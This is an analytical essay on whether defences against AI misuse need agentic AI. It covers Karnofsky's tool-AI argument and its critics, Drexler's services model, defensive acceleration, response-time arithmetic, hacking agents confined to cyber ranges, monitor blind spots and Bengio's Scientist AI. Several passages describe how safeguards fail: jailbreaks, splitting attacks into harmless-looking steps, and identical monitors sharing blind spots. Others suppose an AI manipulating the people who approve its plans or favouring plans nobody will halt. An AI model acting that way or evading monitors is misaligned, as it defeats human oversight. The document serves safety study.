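# Agentic and non-agentic AI as defences against the misuse of AI

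## What agentic and non-agentic mean, and what defence against misuse involves

Misuse of AI means people deliberately using it to cause harm, for example by breaking into computers, making weapons or committing fraud. Much of the defence against misuse also relies on AI. Some defensive programs screen requests to chatbots, while others look for flaws in software or search network traffic records for intruders. Many of these programs only return an answer. Others, which developers call agents or agentic AI, pursue a goal over several steps, using the result of each action to choose the next.

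Researchers disagree about how much of the defensive work needs agents. Some think defenders need AI that acts to keep up with attackers who use it. Others think an agent able to defend a large network is itself a hazard, and that a system which only predicts, answers questions or proves theorems could do much of the same work at less risk.

Using AI to defend and defending against AI differ somewhat. *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence (Cyber AI Profile)* (Megas, Cuthill and colleagues, 2025), a draft from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), lists them as separate areas of work. For example, a bank can use AI against ordinary thieves, and it can use ordinary measures, such as better login checks, against thieves who use AI. The dispute about agents concerns the overlap, where AI is used to defend against attackers who use AI, but much of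 the evidence comes from AI defenders facing attackers of every kind.

### Three pillars of agency

The most useful vocabulary comes from LawZero, a nonprofit research organisation that the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio founded. Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues (2026), in *The Scientist AI*, rest agency on three pillars, each a matter of degree:

- **Affordances** are the actions open to a system. A weighing scale can only display a weight, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code.
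- **Goal-directedness** is the capacity to prefer one state of the world to another, all else being equal. A chess engine has it, because it prefers winning to losing.
- **Intelligence** covers learning, memory and the ability to reason from what one knows.

A system is agentic to the extent that it scores high on all three pillars. Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, give the example of a person with locked-in syndrome, who may be very intelligent but has no affordances and so cannot act on the world. They claim that an AI needs all three pillars to escape human control in the ways they fear, and that removing any one would deal with most of that risk. Fornasiere and colleagues claim only that doing so "substantially reduces" the risk.

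The weaker claim is easier to defend, because affordances rarely fall to zero. Bengio and colleagues note that an AI sealed inside an isolated computer can still affect the world through its human operators. Their claim also concerns loss of control, not misuse. A system with no goals can still answer a poisoner's questions, and they list designing bioweapons as a possible misuse of the non-agentic system they propose.

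Systems that matter for defence fall at different places on this scale. A classifier, which sorts inputs into categories such as "phishing" and "not phishing", sits near the bottom. Its knowledge is narrow, and it outputs a label or a probability. Its training still matters because, according to LawZero, a classifier that learns only to fit its observations has no preferences, but one whose designers artificially give a category double weight does have one.

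An oracle, which only answers questions, can be far more intelligent than a classifier without being much more agentic. How agentic it is depends a good deal on how free its answers are. Many different sentences can answer a question in prose, so an oracle could choose among them to serve an aim. A predictor returns only the probability of a statement or event, and each query has one correct number. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (2026) develops the safety case for one such predictor, the Scientist AI. A pure-theory system, whose only outputs are theories, derivations or proofs, could be highly intelligent and still score close to zero on the other two pillars.

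Chatbots are harder to classify. A language model trained only to predict human text is not goal-directed, according to Fornasiere and colleagues, but developers usually train it further to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly, which adds goals. A scaffold, which is ordinary code that feeds a model inputs and turns its outputs into further queries or actions, can also add goals. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, 2025) instead grades systems from 0 to 5 on autonomy, efficacy (causal impact on the world), goal complexity and generality. It gives ChatGPT-3.5, a plain chatbot, 2 for autonomy, 2 for efficacy and 3 for goal complexity, and gives Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools one grade higher on each. The chatbot's efficacy is above zero because people act on its answers. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel call this acting in a "mediated"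 environment.

A read-only agent may gather and analyse information but may not change anything. It has a goal and chooses its own steps, so it is more agentic than an oracle, but its affordances are narrow. Builders enforce the limit in different ways. In *I2C-GRPO* (2026), which concerns attacks that flood a service with traffic, one agent generates forensic questions about an alert and another retrieves the answers from recorded traffic and a database of background facts. The database queries cannot write data. The system in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) gives the language model no direct access to the company's logs. A model called the Strategist plans the investigation and requests evidence, and a component without a language model carries out the requests. A third component, the Adversary, then tests the Strategist's conclusion against the evidence without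 access to the reasoning behind it.

"Read-only" limits a system less than the name suggests. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) describes a small prototype whose agent could take only read-only actions, yet its output on each alert was a decision to escalate or to close. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but if the decision is wrong the attack continues and nobody is looking. (On six synthetic alerts the agent caught the one real attack in four that a set of fixed rules missed, which is too few to show more than that the design works.)

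An agent with write access, which can lock accounts, edit code or move files, is at the top of the scale. It may contain the same model as the read-only agent. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel stress that one model can have very different profiles depending on its tools and surroundings, and an administrator can change its profile by changing a permission. Agency is therefore a property of the deployment at least as much as of the model.

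### The tasks of defence

NIST's *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cyber Risk Management* (2025) sorts computer security into six functions: govern, identify, protect, detect, respond and recover. Comparing agentic and non-agentic defences requires dividing these functions slightly further and adding one task that the AI developer performs rather than the victim.

- Refusing dangerous help. The model declines a harmful request, or a guardrail does so for it. A guardrail is a check that estimates whether an input, output or action is harmful and blocks it if the risk is too high. Developers cannot impose this on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run without the developer's checks.
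- Finding weaknesses, including vulnerabilities, which are flaws in software that an attacker can exploit.
- Removing weaknesses. For software this usually means writing a patch, testing it and installing it.
- Detecting that an attack is under way.
- Investigating how the attacker got in and what he has reached.
- Containing the attack, so that it does not spread.
- Recovering: putting systems and data back into a state that people can trust.

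Identifying a breach can take much longer than containing it. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) cites a 2024 IBM report in which organisations took an average of 204 days to identify a breach and another 73 to contain it. Nearly three quarters of that time passed before the victim knew of the breach. The same paper reports that as many as 80% of the alerts reaching security teams can be false alarms. Better knowledge could save a lot of time even without any new power to act, though days are a poor measure of damage when an attacker can do most of the harm in the first few hours.

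Biological defence has loose counterparts to these tasks. Companies that make DNA to order can screen orders for dangerous sequences, which resembles refusing dangerous help. Surveillance, such as testing patients or sewage for unusual pathogens, covers detection and part of investigation. Designing a vaccine or drug resembles writing a patch, and making and distributing it resembles installing one. This last comparison is the weakest, because a company can install a patch on thousands of machines in a day, whereas a vaccine needs trials, factories and people willing to take it. People and physical facilities therefore do much of the work after a vaccine is designed, whether the AI that designed it was agentic or not.

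### How an output becomes a defence

An output from a non-agentic system stops no attack until something else happens. There are three ways for it to become a defence.

**A person acts on the prediction.** A predictor puts the chance that a login is fraudulent at 90%, and an analyst phones the employee and locks the account. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel similarly distinguish software that recommends trades from software that executes them, and a medical AI that suggests a diagnosis to a physician from one that administers treatment. Human approval differs because the agent chooses the action, and the person can only accept or refuse it before the agent carries it out. In both cases the defence is no faster than the person, which matters when attackers use software that can run continuously.

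**Fixed code acts on it.** An engineer writes a rule in advance, such as "if the probability of harm is above this threshold, block the request". Bengio and colleagues propose to use their own system as a guardrail in this way. The threshold follows from what mistakes cost. Let *p* be the probability that an event is an attack, *M* the cost of missing an attack and *B* the cost of blocking something innocent. Blocking is the better choice when

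*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *B*, or equivalently *p* > *B* / (*B* + *M*).

If missing an attack is 99 times as bad as wrongly locking an account, the code should lock the account whenever *p* exceeds 1%. The predictor supplies only *p* and people set *B* and *M*, so the preference between these two errors is written in a line of code that anyone with access can read and change.

A predictor with a rule attached does not count as an agent under an old textbook test. *Towards Agentic AI Governance* (2026), a review of 21 works on the subject, traces many authors' idea of autonomy to Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, who wrote that an agent "lacks autonomy" to the extent that it relies on its designer's prior knowledge rather than its own perception and learning. *CAI Fluency* (2025) applies a similar test to security tools, separating automation, which executes predefined tasks, from autonomy, which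 requires adapting to a changing environment.

The line is still easy to cross by accident. Bengio and colleagues warn that a user could repeatedly ask their system what an agent would do to reach some goal, let outside code carry out each answer, and feed the new observations back in. The loop as a whole would then be an agent, even though none of its parts is one. Whether a setup crosses the line depends on how wide a range of actions the code will take in response to the system's answers, and whether the results return as new queries. Code that runs any command a model writes crosses it, but code that can only lock one account does not. Reasonable people could disagree about code that can carry out any of fifty fixed responses and feeds the results back.

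**A proof reduces the need to act.** Suppose a system proves that a program can never, on any input, write outside the memory set aside for it. Attackers then cannot exploit that kind of flaw in the program, so there is no such attack to detect or contain. Nobody has to trust the system that found the proof, because a much simpler program can check it. Fornasiere and colleagues place their own design in this tradition of powerful, untrusted provers and limited, trustworthy verifiers. A person still has to install the proved program, but only once and before any attack. The proof also covers only the property that someone specified.

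### A stolen password, step by step

An attacker wants to break into a company's network. He asks a chatbot for help with a fake login page, sends the link to an employee and collects her password. That night he logs in as her. He reads her files, finds a colleague's password in one of them, and installs a program that will let him back in later. The table covers the defence from before the theft to the final repairs.

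| Task | What the defender must know | What has to happen | Who or what could do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refuse help | Whether the request for a login page serves a fraud | Withhold the answer | The chatbot, or a guardrail run by the developer |
| Find the weakness | Which accounts open with a password alone | A search of the settings | A script, an administrator with an oracle, or a read-only agent |
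| Remove it | Whether a second login check would lock out legitimate users | Change the login settings | An administrator, or an agent with write access |
| Detect | How likely it is that the employee made this login | Raise an alert | A predictor, with fixed code to pass on high scores |
| Investigate | What the intruder touched, and in what order | Search the logs | An analyst with an oracle, or a read-only agent |
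| Contain | Which accounts and machines he controls, and the cost of cutting them off | End his sessions, lock accounts, isolate machines | Fixed code, an analyst, or an agent with write access |
| Recover | Which backups are clean, and whether he left a way back in | Delete his program, change passwords, restore files | Administrators with scripts, or an agent with write access |

A predictor is well suited to detection, which consists of estimating one probability from the hour, the place and the employee's habits. It is less suited to investigation, where each answer determines the next question. For example, it makes sense to ask what the colleague's account did next only after the logs show that someone opened it from the employee's computer. An analyst can put such questions to an oracle one at a time, or a read-only agent can choose them itself, and neither approach requires the power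 to change anything.

Containment is the most difficult step in the example to assign, and the one with the strongest case for using an agent with write access. NIST suggests that organisations consider letting security software automate some containment, such as quarantining malware or moving a compromised computer to an isolated network, while incident handlers can still choose actions manually. The organisation's leadership may have to decide whether to shut down or rebuild a critical service. A rule that locks any account after a suspicious login would stop the intruder's first session within seconds. However, it would not lock the colleague's account unless its designer had foreseen that the intruder would move there, and it would show the intruder that someone had noticed him. NIST describes a related tension between recovering quickly and watching an attacker long enough to understand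 what he has done.

A proof that the login software contains no flaws would not have helped, because the software is working as intended when it admits someone who types the right password. If the company had also required a physical security key, a proof that the software never skips that check might have helped, because the stolen password alone would then have been useless.

### Requiring an action and choosing it

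Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000), in *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation*, separate four functions that a machine can take over: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting an action and carrying the action out. Designers can automate each of them to a different degree. Later work sometimes folds the four into one. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* defines a single level of autonomy,

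*A* = 1 − (*λ*₁*C* + *λ*₂*R*)(1 − *T*),

where *C* is the complexity of a task, *R* its risk, *T* the analyst's trust in the AI, and *λ*₁ and *λ*₂ are weights. Human involvement is then simply 1 − *A*. The direction is sensible: riskier and more complex tasks should leave less to the machine, and earned trust should leave it more. But a single number cannot describe a company whose software locks an account within a second of an analyst's decision and never makes that decision itself. Carrying out the action is fully automatic there, and selecting it is fully manual.

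A task can require action, the last of the four functions, without requiring an AI to choose that action, which is the third. The stolen password requires action because the intruder stays in until something locks him out. But an engineer could have made the choice to lock him out by writing a rule a year earlier, or an analyst on the night shift could make it. An AI has to make the choice only where the engineer could not have foreseen the situation and the analyst could not judge it well enough or soon enough.

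## Arguments in principle for and against agents as defenders

Researchers debated whether an AI should choose actions long before any AI was capable enough to be useful against hackers. The early arguments were about an AI that might act against its operators, rather than about people who misuse AI, but both sides of the dispute about defence have borrowed from them.

### Tool AI

Karnofsky (2012) set off the best-known round of the debate with a critical review of the Singularity Institute, a nonprofit that worked on making superhuman AI safe. Holden Karnofsky, then co-executive director of the charity evaluator GiveWell, complained that the institute had neglected a safer kind of AI, which he called a tool. His example was Google Maps, which scores possible routes and displays the best one, which the driver can take, adjust by changing the settings, or ignore. He described tools and agents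 as programs that both begin by calculating which action *A* would maximise some parameter *P*, given a data set *D*. A tool then displays *A*, along with its likely consequences and some alternatives, whereas an agent carries *A* out.

His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Intelligence involves listing possible actions and scoring them, and a program can do both before carrying any of them out.
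2. Where the scoring is a separate step in the code, a programmer can replace the instruction to execute the best action with an instruction to display it.
3. A program that only displays its results is not trying to maximise anything, so it has no reason to mislead the user.
4. Therefore even a system far more intelligent than people could run as a tool, and it would be extremely useful and much safer than an agent.

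Karnofsky was not highly confident in the claim about intelligence, but he thought the history of software supported it, since practically every program he knew of could run as a tool.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the institute, replied that most software does not work this way. Computers reallocate memory without human approval, and trading programs place orders within microseconds. Designers leave people out when their advice isn't worth the trouble of getting. He also thought that most of the difficulty was hidden in the display step. If a chess program recommends a pawn move, the full explanation is a tree of billions of positions. If an AI recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, perhaps nobody can check that it would work. The designer could require plans that people understand, but the program would then have to choose explanations for their effect on the user's beliefs,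 which is a way of steering the user.

Stuart Armstrong made the same point in *Tools versus agents*. A real plan might begin with "type this sequence of commands", so the person who approves it is judging only a summary of it. If the AI rates summaries by whether people will later agree that they were good, a plan that changes what people think can score very well. Armstrong also noticed that people can abandon a plan halfway, so a program that ranks plans by their chance of success will favour the ones that nobody will want to stop until it is too late. He concluded that a tool would be only slightly safer than a free agent.

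Some readers answered that Armstrong had assumed an opaque program with intentions of its own. One of them drew what seems to me the key distinction in the exchange.

A program can report which plan would score highest if someone carried it out, or it can choose whichever report leads to the highest score. Only the second kind has an incentive to manipulate its reader. Bengio and colleagues' Scientist AI, a predictor without goals, is an attempt to build the first kind.

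Defenders also face a more ordinary version of the approval problem that involves no deception. An analyst who reads "block these 4,000 addresses, which belong to the attacker" can check perhaps twenty of them. If the summary is wrong about the rest, he will approve the mistake.

Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom examined a related proposal, the oracle, in *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They criticised various methods of controlling an oracle and found that even this narrow approach was considerably difficult. Karnofsky objected that they treated the oracle as a confined agent with its own aims, whereas his tool had no aims and did not need to be confined. Whether or not it has aims, an oracle helps attackers as readily as defenders unless somebody controls who can question it.

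Karnofsky did consider one kind of misuse, after people told him that somebody would build agents anyway to gain power over rivals. He replied that anyone that reckless would also ignore any theory of safe AI, and that the right answer was security measures to stop people from launching unsafe agents. He did not say who or what would enforce these measures.

His point about separable steps has held up rather well for language models, because the scaffold that executes a model's output is ordinary code that a programmer can leave out. But an attacker can put it back just as easily, so a defender who leaves it out makes his own system safer without restricting the attacker's.

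### Why tools might lose to agents

A commenter on *Holden Karnofsky's Singularity Institute Objection 2*, a repost of that part of the review, listed autopilots, guided missiles and security systems among the systems that people already allow to act because they are faster or more capable. Gwern Branwen, an independent writer on AI, made a much fuller argument in 2016.

Gwern argues that agents are better than tools at acting, because they do not wait for a person. He adds that they are also better at learning and reasoning, because thinking involves many choices. An agent can choose which data to collect, which calculations to run and for how long, when to consult a database, and what experiment to try next, while a tool has to work with what somebody gives it. Gwern concludes that people who use agents will outcompete people who use tools in both action and intelligence, so an agreement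 to use only tools would not last.

The claim about learning applies well to investigating a break-in. Suppose an intruder has passed through ten of a company's 10,000 accounts, and each account's log shows only which account he used next. An investigator who chooses each log after reading the previous one reads ten logs, while one who must choose them all in advance needs nearly all 10,000 to be sure of following the trail.

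However, neither investigator needs the power to change anything. Karnofsky had already allowed his tool a fixed set of safe actions for collecting data, and he expected people to stop reviewing particular steps once experience had shown that those steps worked. A read-only agent extends this idea. This particular trail doesn't even require an agent, because a short program could follow the rule "open the log of the next account". Some useful experiments do change things, such as running a suspicious program to see what it does, but a defender can do this on an isolated computer. So Gwern's claim about learning is a good reason to let an AI choose what it looks at, but it does little to justify letting the AI lock accounts.

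His claim about action is relevant to locking accounts, but it is most convincing where two parties compete at the same job, as two trading firms do. Attackers and defenders have different jobs. The defender owns the network, can usually read more of the code, and decides which ways into the network exist, so a defence can work without being as intelligent as the attacker. Drexler and Yudkowsky came to nearly opposite conclusions about whether such advantages could hold against very capable attackers.

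### Whether passive defences can be strong enough

Eric Drexler, an engineer known for his early work on nanotechnology, argued in a 2019 report for the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford that a well-prepared world could withstand hostile superintelligent agents. He expects highly capable AI to arrive as a collection of services, each doing a bounded task, before anyone builds a general agent with goals of its own. People could use those services to strengthen their defences on an enormous scale and without opposition, because no hostile agent of similar ability would exist yet.

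Part of the argument depends on how Bostrom defines a "superpower". An agent has a superpower in hacking, for example, only if its hacking ability substantially exceeds that of the rest of civilisation combined. An agent can therefore be far better at hacking than any present-day person and still have no superpower, if the defenders' systems are just as good and started earlier.

Drexler proposes four steps:

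- AI systems compete to design attacks and defences, in simulations that favour the attacker.
- People build the defences that come out of this, with resources to spare, before they need them.
- Surveillance collects enough information to put an upper limit on the physical threat that any untrusted party could pose.
- Security services use that information to forestall threats, by intervening or by limiting what the party can get hold of.

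The first two steps are hardening, and Drexler cites operating systems with mathematically proven security guarantees as an existing example. The other two never end, and they involve watching people and stopping them. Drexler maintains that AI can help to design and carry out a security service's policies without being an agent that maximises a goal. He may well be right, but the AI would still have a great many affordances, so his defence gives little reason to think question-answering AI alone will be enough.

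The scheme's most doubtful assumption is that defenders can prepare unopposed. Criminals can use AI while the defenders are still preparing. A country that obtained the services first might also prefer to dominate its rivals rather than protect them. Drexler sets aside most questions about how rival powers would reach agreement, and he admits that his sketch raises more questions than he can explore in it.

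Yudkowsky's 2022 essay on the dangers of advanced AI reaches a much bleaker view. MIRI, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which is the Singularity Institute under a later name, has published an edited version. The steps that concern defence are these:

1. Chips are everywhere and knowledge of algorithms keeps spreading. Two years after the leading developer can destroy the world, five others can too.
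2. A harmless system stops none of them. A sponge is very safe, as Yudkowsky remarks, and owning one prevents nothing.
3. Somebody must therefore use AI for a task drastic enough to keep everyone else from building a world-destroying system. His illustration is burning all the world's GPUs, the chips that run AI, though he does not advocate it.
4. A system capable of such a task is dangerous unless its builders have designed it successfully not to do harm, much as a nuclear core needs active measures to keep it from melting down.
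5. Therefore no system is both weak enough to be safe by default and strong enough to protect the world.

Yudkowsky supports the fourth step partly by noting that nobody has named a weak use of AI that would stop others from building a dangerous AI. If one existed, he thinks, people would need a good explanation of why they could not do it already. He dismisses the possibility a little too quickly, because some things are hard to produce but harmless to possess, such as a proof that a program has no flaw of a certain kind, and an AI might supply them where people could not. But such proofs would not stop a determined developer from building a dangerous AI.

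Most defences against misuse can be useful without stopping every attack. Stopping 95% of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, is well worthwhile because the other victims can usually recover, but stopping 95% of attempts to release a civilisation-ending plague is not enough. Yudkowsky's conclusion is therefore stronger the more damage a single misuser can do. Even in the worst case, though, the party that acts need not be an AI. Yudkowsky writes that restraint by the big developers only gains time unless hardware and software progress both stop worldwide, and governments would have to carry out such a halt.

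Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum cryptocurrency platform, proposed a different approach in 2023 called defensive acceleration, or d/acc. He observes that some technologies make it easier to protect than to attack, while others do the reverse. An authority with enough control to stop every attacker could also oppress everybody else, and people disagree about whom to trust with that much power. He concludes that society should speed up technologies that protect people without anyone having to decide who is good and who is bad, such as air filtering that removes germs and cryptography that keeps data private.

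Hardly any of these protections are agents. AI might help design an air filter, but the filter has no goals and doesn't need a list of suspects. Like Drexler, Buterin prefers to prepare early, but he disagrees with Drexler about surveillance.

Some protective technology, such as a program that finds flaws in code, is just as useful to attackers. A filter also protects nobody until people have installed it, which may take longer than an attacker needs. Buterin addressed this problem of timing in 2025, writing that if legal liability for AI developers proved too weak, he would favour a means of cutting the world's available computing power sharply for a year or two. That would require somebody to hold power over everybody's computers, which is hard to reconcile with protecting people without controlling them.

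### The speed argument

The most direct argument for agents as defenders is that people are too slow. It applies to any defence that works by responding to an attack already under way. Such a defence succeeds only if

detection time + decision time + action time < the time the attacker needs to spread.

"Spread" here means reaching the point at which the damage becomes unacceptable. Moving two terms across gives the time left for deciding:

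decision time < spread time − detection time − action time.

In an example with invented numbers, an intruder works by hand and needs eight hours to get from a stolen account to the company's backups. In a second invented example, a hostile program starts with one machine and doubles the number it controls every two minutes. The company can cope with losing up to 64 machines, a number the program reaches after six doublings, or twelve minutes. In both examples, an analyst takes 45 minutes to reach an alert and approve a response, while an agent takes 20 seconds.

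| | Intruder working by hand | Self-spreading program |
|---|---|---|
| Time to spread | 480 minutes | 12 minutes |
| Detection time | 30 minutes | 2 minutes |
| Action time | 5 minutes | 1 minute |
| Time left for deciding | 445 minutes | 9 minutes |
| Total with human approval | 80 minutes, in time | 48 minutes, too late |
| Total with an agent | About 35 minutes, in time | About 3 minutes, in time |

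Human approval is easily fast enough against the intruder who works by hand. An agent would act three quarters of an hour sooner, and the intruder might read more files in that time, but he would not reach the backups either way. Against the program, human approval is too slow. Even an analyst who was already at his desk and decided in ten minutes would finish a minute late, with about 90 machines lost, whereas the agent would finish when the program held about three.

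Deciding faster doesn't help if an attack finishes spreading before it is detected. If the company had needed fifteen minutes to notice the program, neither the analyst nor the agent could have saved the company, and buying a better predictor would have helped more.

The inequality also leaves out mistakes, and companies ask for human approval largely because so many alarms are false. If four alarms in five are false, an alarm has a 0.2 probability of being a real attack. Under the threshold rule for blocking, an automatic response makes sense only where missing an attack would do more than four times as much harm as a wrong block. Locking one account for an hour will usually meet that condition, but disconnecting a hospital's network may not.

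People can accept all of this arithmetic and still doubt that defenders need agents, because a fixed rule, like the one that could lock out the password thief, leaves almost nothing to decide during the attack. A manager can also authorise some of the less disruptive responses in advance and keep the more disruptive ones for human approval.

Hardening increases the attacker's side of the inequality, which is the time the program takes to spread. Suppose the company puts extra login checks between the parts of its network, so that the program needs thirty minutes for each doubling. Six doublings then take three hours, and the analyst's 48 minutes are enough. If the company removes the flaw that lets the program spread, the spread time is infinite and nobody has to respond.

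Both replies depend on the defender foreseeing the attack. An attacker who learns a fixed rule can stay just below its threshold or trigger it on purpose. For example, if software locks an account after several failed logins, anyone who knows the staff's usernames can lock out the whole company. Hardening has to reach every machine that matters, including old equipment that nobody maintains. The case for agents is strongest for fast, unforeseen attacks that exploit a vulnerability nobody fixed. It is also stronger if the defender can easily undo the agent's response, because an attacker may plant false evidence to make the agent lock out the wrong people.

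### Teaching defenders to attack

Defenders can also use agents to find vulnerabilities before an attack. *To Defend Against Cyber Attacks, We Must Teach AI Agents to Hack* (Zhuo, Ding and colleagues, 2026) argues that these agents should be able to carry out attacks themselves.

Their argument begins with what attacks cost. For more than a decade, they write, a shortage of skilled people has protected most targets. Attackers could afford to study a few valuable victims closely or to hit thousands with the same generic tool. Agents remove that limit. An attack pays when

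chance of success × payoff > cost of the attempt.

Suppose a break-in costs a criminal $5,000 in skilled labour. He will ignore a small firm that would yield $500. If an agent can make the attempt for $1, the same firm is worth attacking as long as more than one attempt in 500 succeeds, so the agent does not have to be an expert hacker or even reliable. It can also read a victim's documents and tailor the attack to whatever is most valuable there, which used to cost too much for ordinary victims. Zhuo and colleagues have in mind an attacker who is after money and knows the technology well, but is short of labour and has none of the special resources of a state.

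They then explain why they expect the usual safeguards on AI models to fail against him:

- Developers can filter attack code out of the training data. But a model that reasons well about software can work out attacks for itself, and an agent can look up what its training left out.
- Developers can train the model to refuse. Users keep finding jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around refusals, and anyone who can retrain the model can remove the refusals cheaply.
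- Developers can alter the model's internal representations to suppress dangerous behaviour. Such changes often fail in situations that the developers did not test.
- Guardrails can check prompts and answers, but an attacker can divide the work into steps that each look harmless. On a model that he runs himself, he can leave the guardrail out.
- Access limits can restrict who uses a model. They stop working once the model leaks, somebody reproduces it, or its developer releases the weights.

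The case is strongest for open-weight models, where the attacker controls every check, and less decisive for a commercial service. A guardrail that forces a criminal to make twenty attempts instead of one raises his costs twentyfold, so by the inequality above, some of his victims are no longer worth attacking. Zhuo and colleagues themselves grant that safeguards may slow misuse for a while.

Their premises also don't fully support their conclusion, because even if every safeguard on models failed, defenders could still protect the software under attack by other means, such as better login checks or programs with proven properties. The paper excludes such defences from its scope. It argues for attacking agents in particular on the grounds that ordinary flaw-finding lists weaknesses without showing how an attacker would use them. An agent that tries to exploit the flaws shows which ones are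 a real danger and which to fix first.

Zhuo and colleagues want tests that cover a whole attack, because existing ones omit important stages, such as linking several exploits together. They also want developers to train agents directly for security work, rather than only wrap a general model in a fixed sequence of prompts. Cyber ranges, which are simulated networks built for practice, suit this training because an exploit either works or fails, which gives the trainer a clear basis for rewarding the agent.

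Their third proposal is to control attacking agents. Developers would test each version of an agent and assign it to a tier that determines where it may run. The agent would operate only in audited cyber ranges, cut off from the internet, with a log of every tool call. Developers would then use its findings to produce patches, tests and separate defensive agents that detect attacks, trace their causes and repair the damage. Only these defensive products would leave the range.

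The dual-use objection is that such a defender is also an attack tool. Finding a flaw in one's own program takes the same skill as finding it in a stranger's, and showing that the flaw is dangerous requires writing a working attack. Anyone who steals or copies the agent gets both abilities. Yudkowsky makes the same point about capabilities in general, writing that nobody can build a system able to drive red cars but not blue ones.

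Zhuo and colleagues accept that keeping such skills in responsible hands would be very hard, and they doubt that training the model to behave would be enough. They suggest access controls and privilege isolation. But they had dismissed access limits as a defence against misuse partly because restricted models can leak. The two positions are compatible only if guarding a few agents in closed laboratories is much easier than policing a product with millions of users. It probably is, but a single theft would still defeat the safeguards, and thieves would have the most reason to target the most capable attacking agent.

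Separating the attacker from its defensive products reduces the danger but does not remove it. An agent that traces the cause of a break-in needs much of the knowledge used to carry it out. Attackers can also study a published patch to find the flaw it fixes, then exploit that flaw against people who have not yet installed the patch.

Under this proposal, the attacking agent chooses its own steps and has broad powers, but only inside a copy of the network. The real network receives just a report or a patch, and a person or a fixed test can decide whether to install the patch. Defenders could gain much of what Gwern expects from agents, including the freedom to experiment, without giving an AI write access to the systems they are protecting.

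### Irreversible harm and identical monitors

Many proposals for using agents safely rely on a second system to monitor them. In *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability*, Nagaraj and Lee (2026) of the US Federal Reserve study mathematically how much such monitoring can achieve at financial firms whose agents share the same underlying model.

They adapt a formula that banks use for loans. A bank estimates its expected loss by multiplying the probability that the borrower defaults, the share of the debt it would then lose, and the amount owed. Nagaraj and Lee write, for a single agent,

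expected harm = probability of a harmful action × severity × blast radius,

where the blast radius is how far the harm reaches. Monitoring and the ability to reverse actions can reduce expected harm in ordinary cases. Irreversible harm is different in their model, because they assume that review cannot intercept an irreversible action. From this they prove that no control short of prevention can satisfy a strict limit on the worst losses.

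A later part of the model follows the system through time, under a similar assumption. The probability of an eventual irreversible catastrophe depends only on the underlying rate of such events, so no policy of monitoring and intervention changes it. In the simplest version, the rate *h* is constant and the probability of a catastrophe within *t* years is 1 − e^(−*ht*). With an invented rate of 1% a year, the probability over ten years is about 9.5%, whether the firm has ten monitors or none. If the firm halves the rate by removing some of the agents' powers, the probability falls to about 4.9%.

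These results depend mostly on the assumption, so their practical relevance depends on which actions it fits. It fits the publication of stolen medical records, because nobody can make readers forget them. It does not fit a payment that a bank holds for an hour before sending, because a monitor can cancel the payment during that hour. It also does not fit an agent that needs a person's approval to act, provided that the person would notice the problem. Delays and compulsory approvals are themselves structural measures that somebody has to build in beforehand, and Nagaraj and Lee recommend broadly this kind of measure.

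An extension of the model covers attackers who choose their targets. If many firms use agents based on one model, an attacker can use the same exploit against all of them, so the attacker's gain grows with the number of firms while the costs may not. Better detection can increase irreversible harm, because an attacker with a fixed amount of effort will shift it towards the irreversible harms that detection cannot stop. Firms also spend too little on prevention, since part of the benefit goes to other firms to which the harm would otherwise have spread.

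In the model, prevention has an even greater advantage when attackers and defenders both improve over time. Detection has to keep up with every advance in the attacker's ability, but if the defender removes a dangerous affordance altogether, no later advance lets the attacker use it.

The model also includes a limit on what additional monitors can detect. Such a limit arises when monitors are identical, because they share blind spots. Suppose each monitor misses 10% of attacks. If their misses were independent, ten monitors would all miss only one attack in ten billion. But if 4% of attacks exploit a weakness in the AI model on which every monitor is based, all the monitors will miss that 4%, whether there are ten or a hundred. Monitors based on different AI models would help to the extent that their mistakes differ.

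Nagaraj and Lee describe their numbers as illustrative, and nobody has yet fitted their model to data from real deployments. The model does not show how large the shared blind spot is or how many harmful actions cannot be undone. They recommend policies that limit dependence on any single foundation model, a general model on which developers build many products, before problems occur.

That advice applies to predictors as well as agents. A company that replaced all its defensive agents with predictors based on the same model would keep the shared blind spots. But if agents have write access, a fault in the shared model can let an attack through and can also make them all lock out legitimate users at once.

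## Scientist AI, a predictor without goals used as a defence

Bengio has spent several years designing an AI that could check what other systems do without having goals of its own. He wanted it mainly to keep AI from escaping human control. He and his colleagues have also discussed whether it would help against people who misuse AI, and their claims about this have become more modest with each version.

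### From theorist to predictor

The proposal began in May 2023 with Bengio's blog post *AI Scientists*. He imagined an AI modelled on a scientist who reads everything and develops theories but never runs an experiment. In the post, one neural network, the AI Scientist, generates theories that fit the data, and a second learns from it how to answer questions. Bengio called the second network the "AI Agent" because someone could ask it how to achieve a goal and then act on the answers. He considered the AI Scientist the safest kind of AI.

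He suggested banning powerful AI systems that act in the world unless their developers could prove them safe. Another option was to have a network of this kind check other AIs. It would estimate the chance that a proposed action would cause major harm, and software would reject the action if the chance exceeded a tiny threshold chosen by people.

Bengio has since revised the post. *Annotated reply to Bengio's "AI Scientists"*, a response on the forum LessWrong, quotes a sentence from the original about AI systems whose subgoals might drift away from what people want. The current version of that sentence also mentions goals that are "malicious in the wrong hands", and the current post lists help with bioweapons and cyberattacks among the problems that a theory-only AI would avoid altogether. Bengio did warn that guidelines for building safe AI would not stop ill-intentioned people from building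 unsafe AI, which he considered mainly a political and legal problem.

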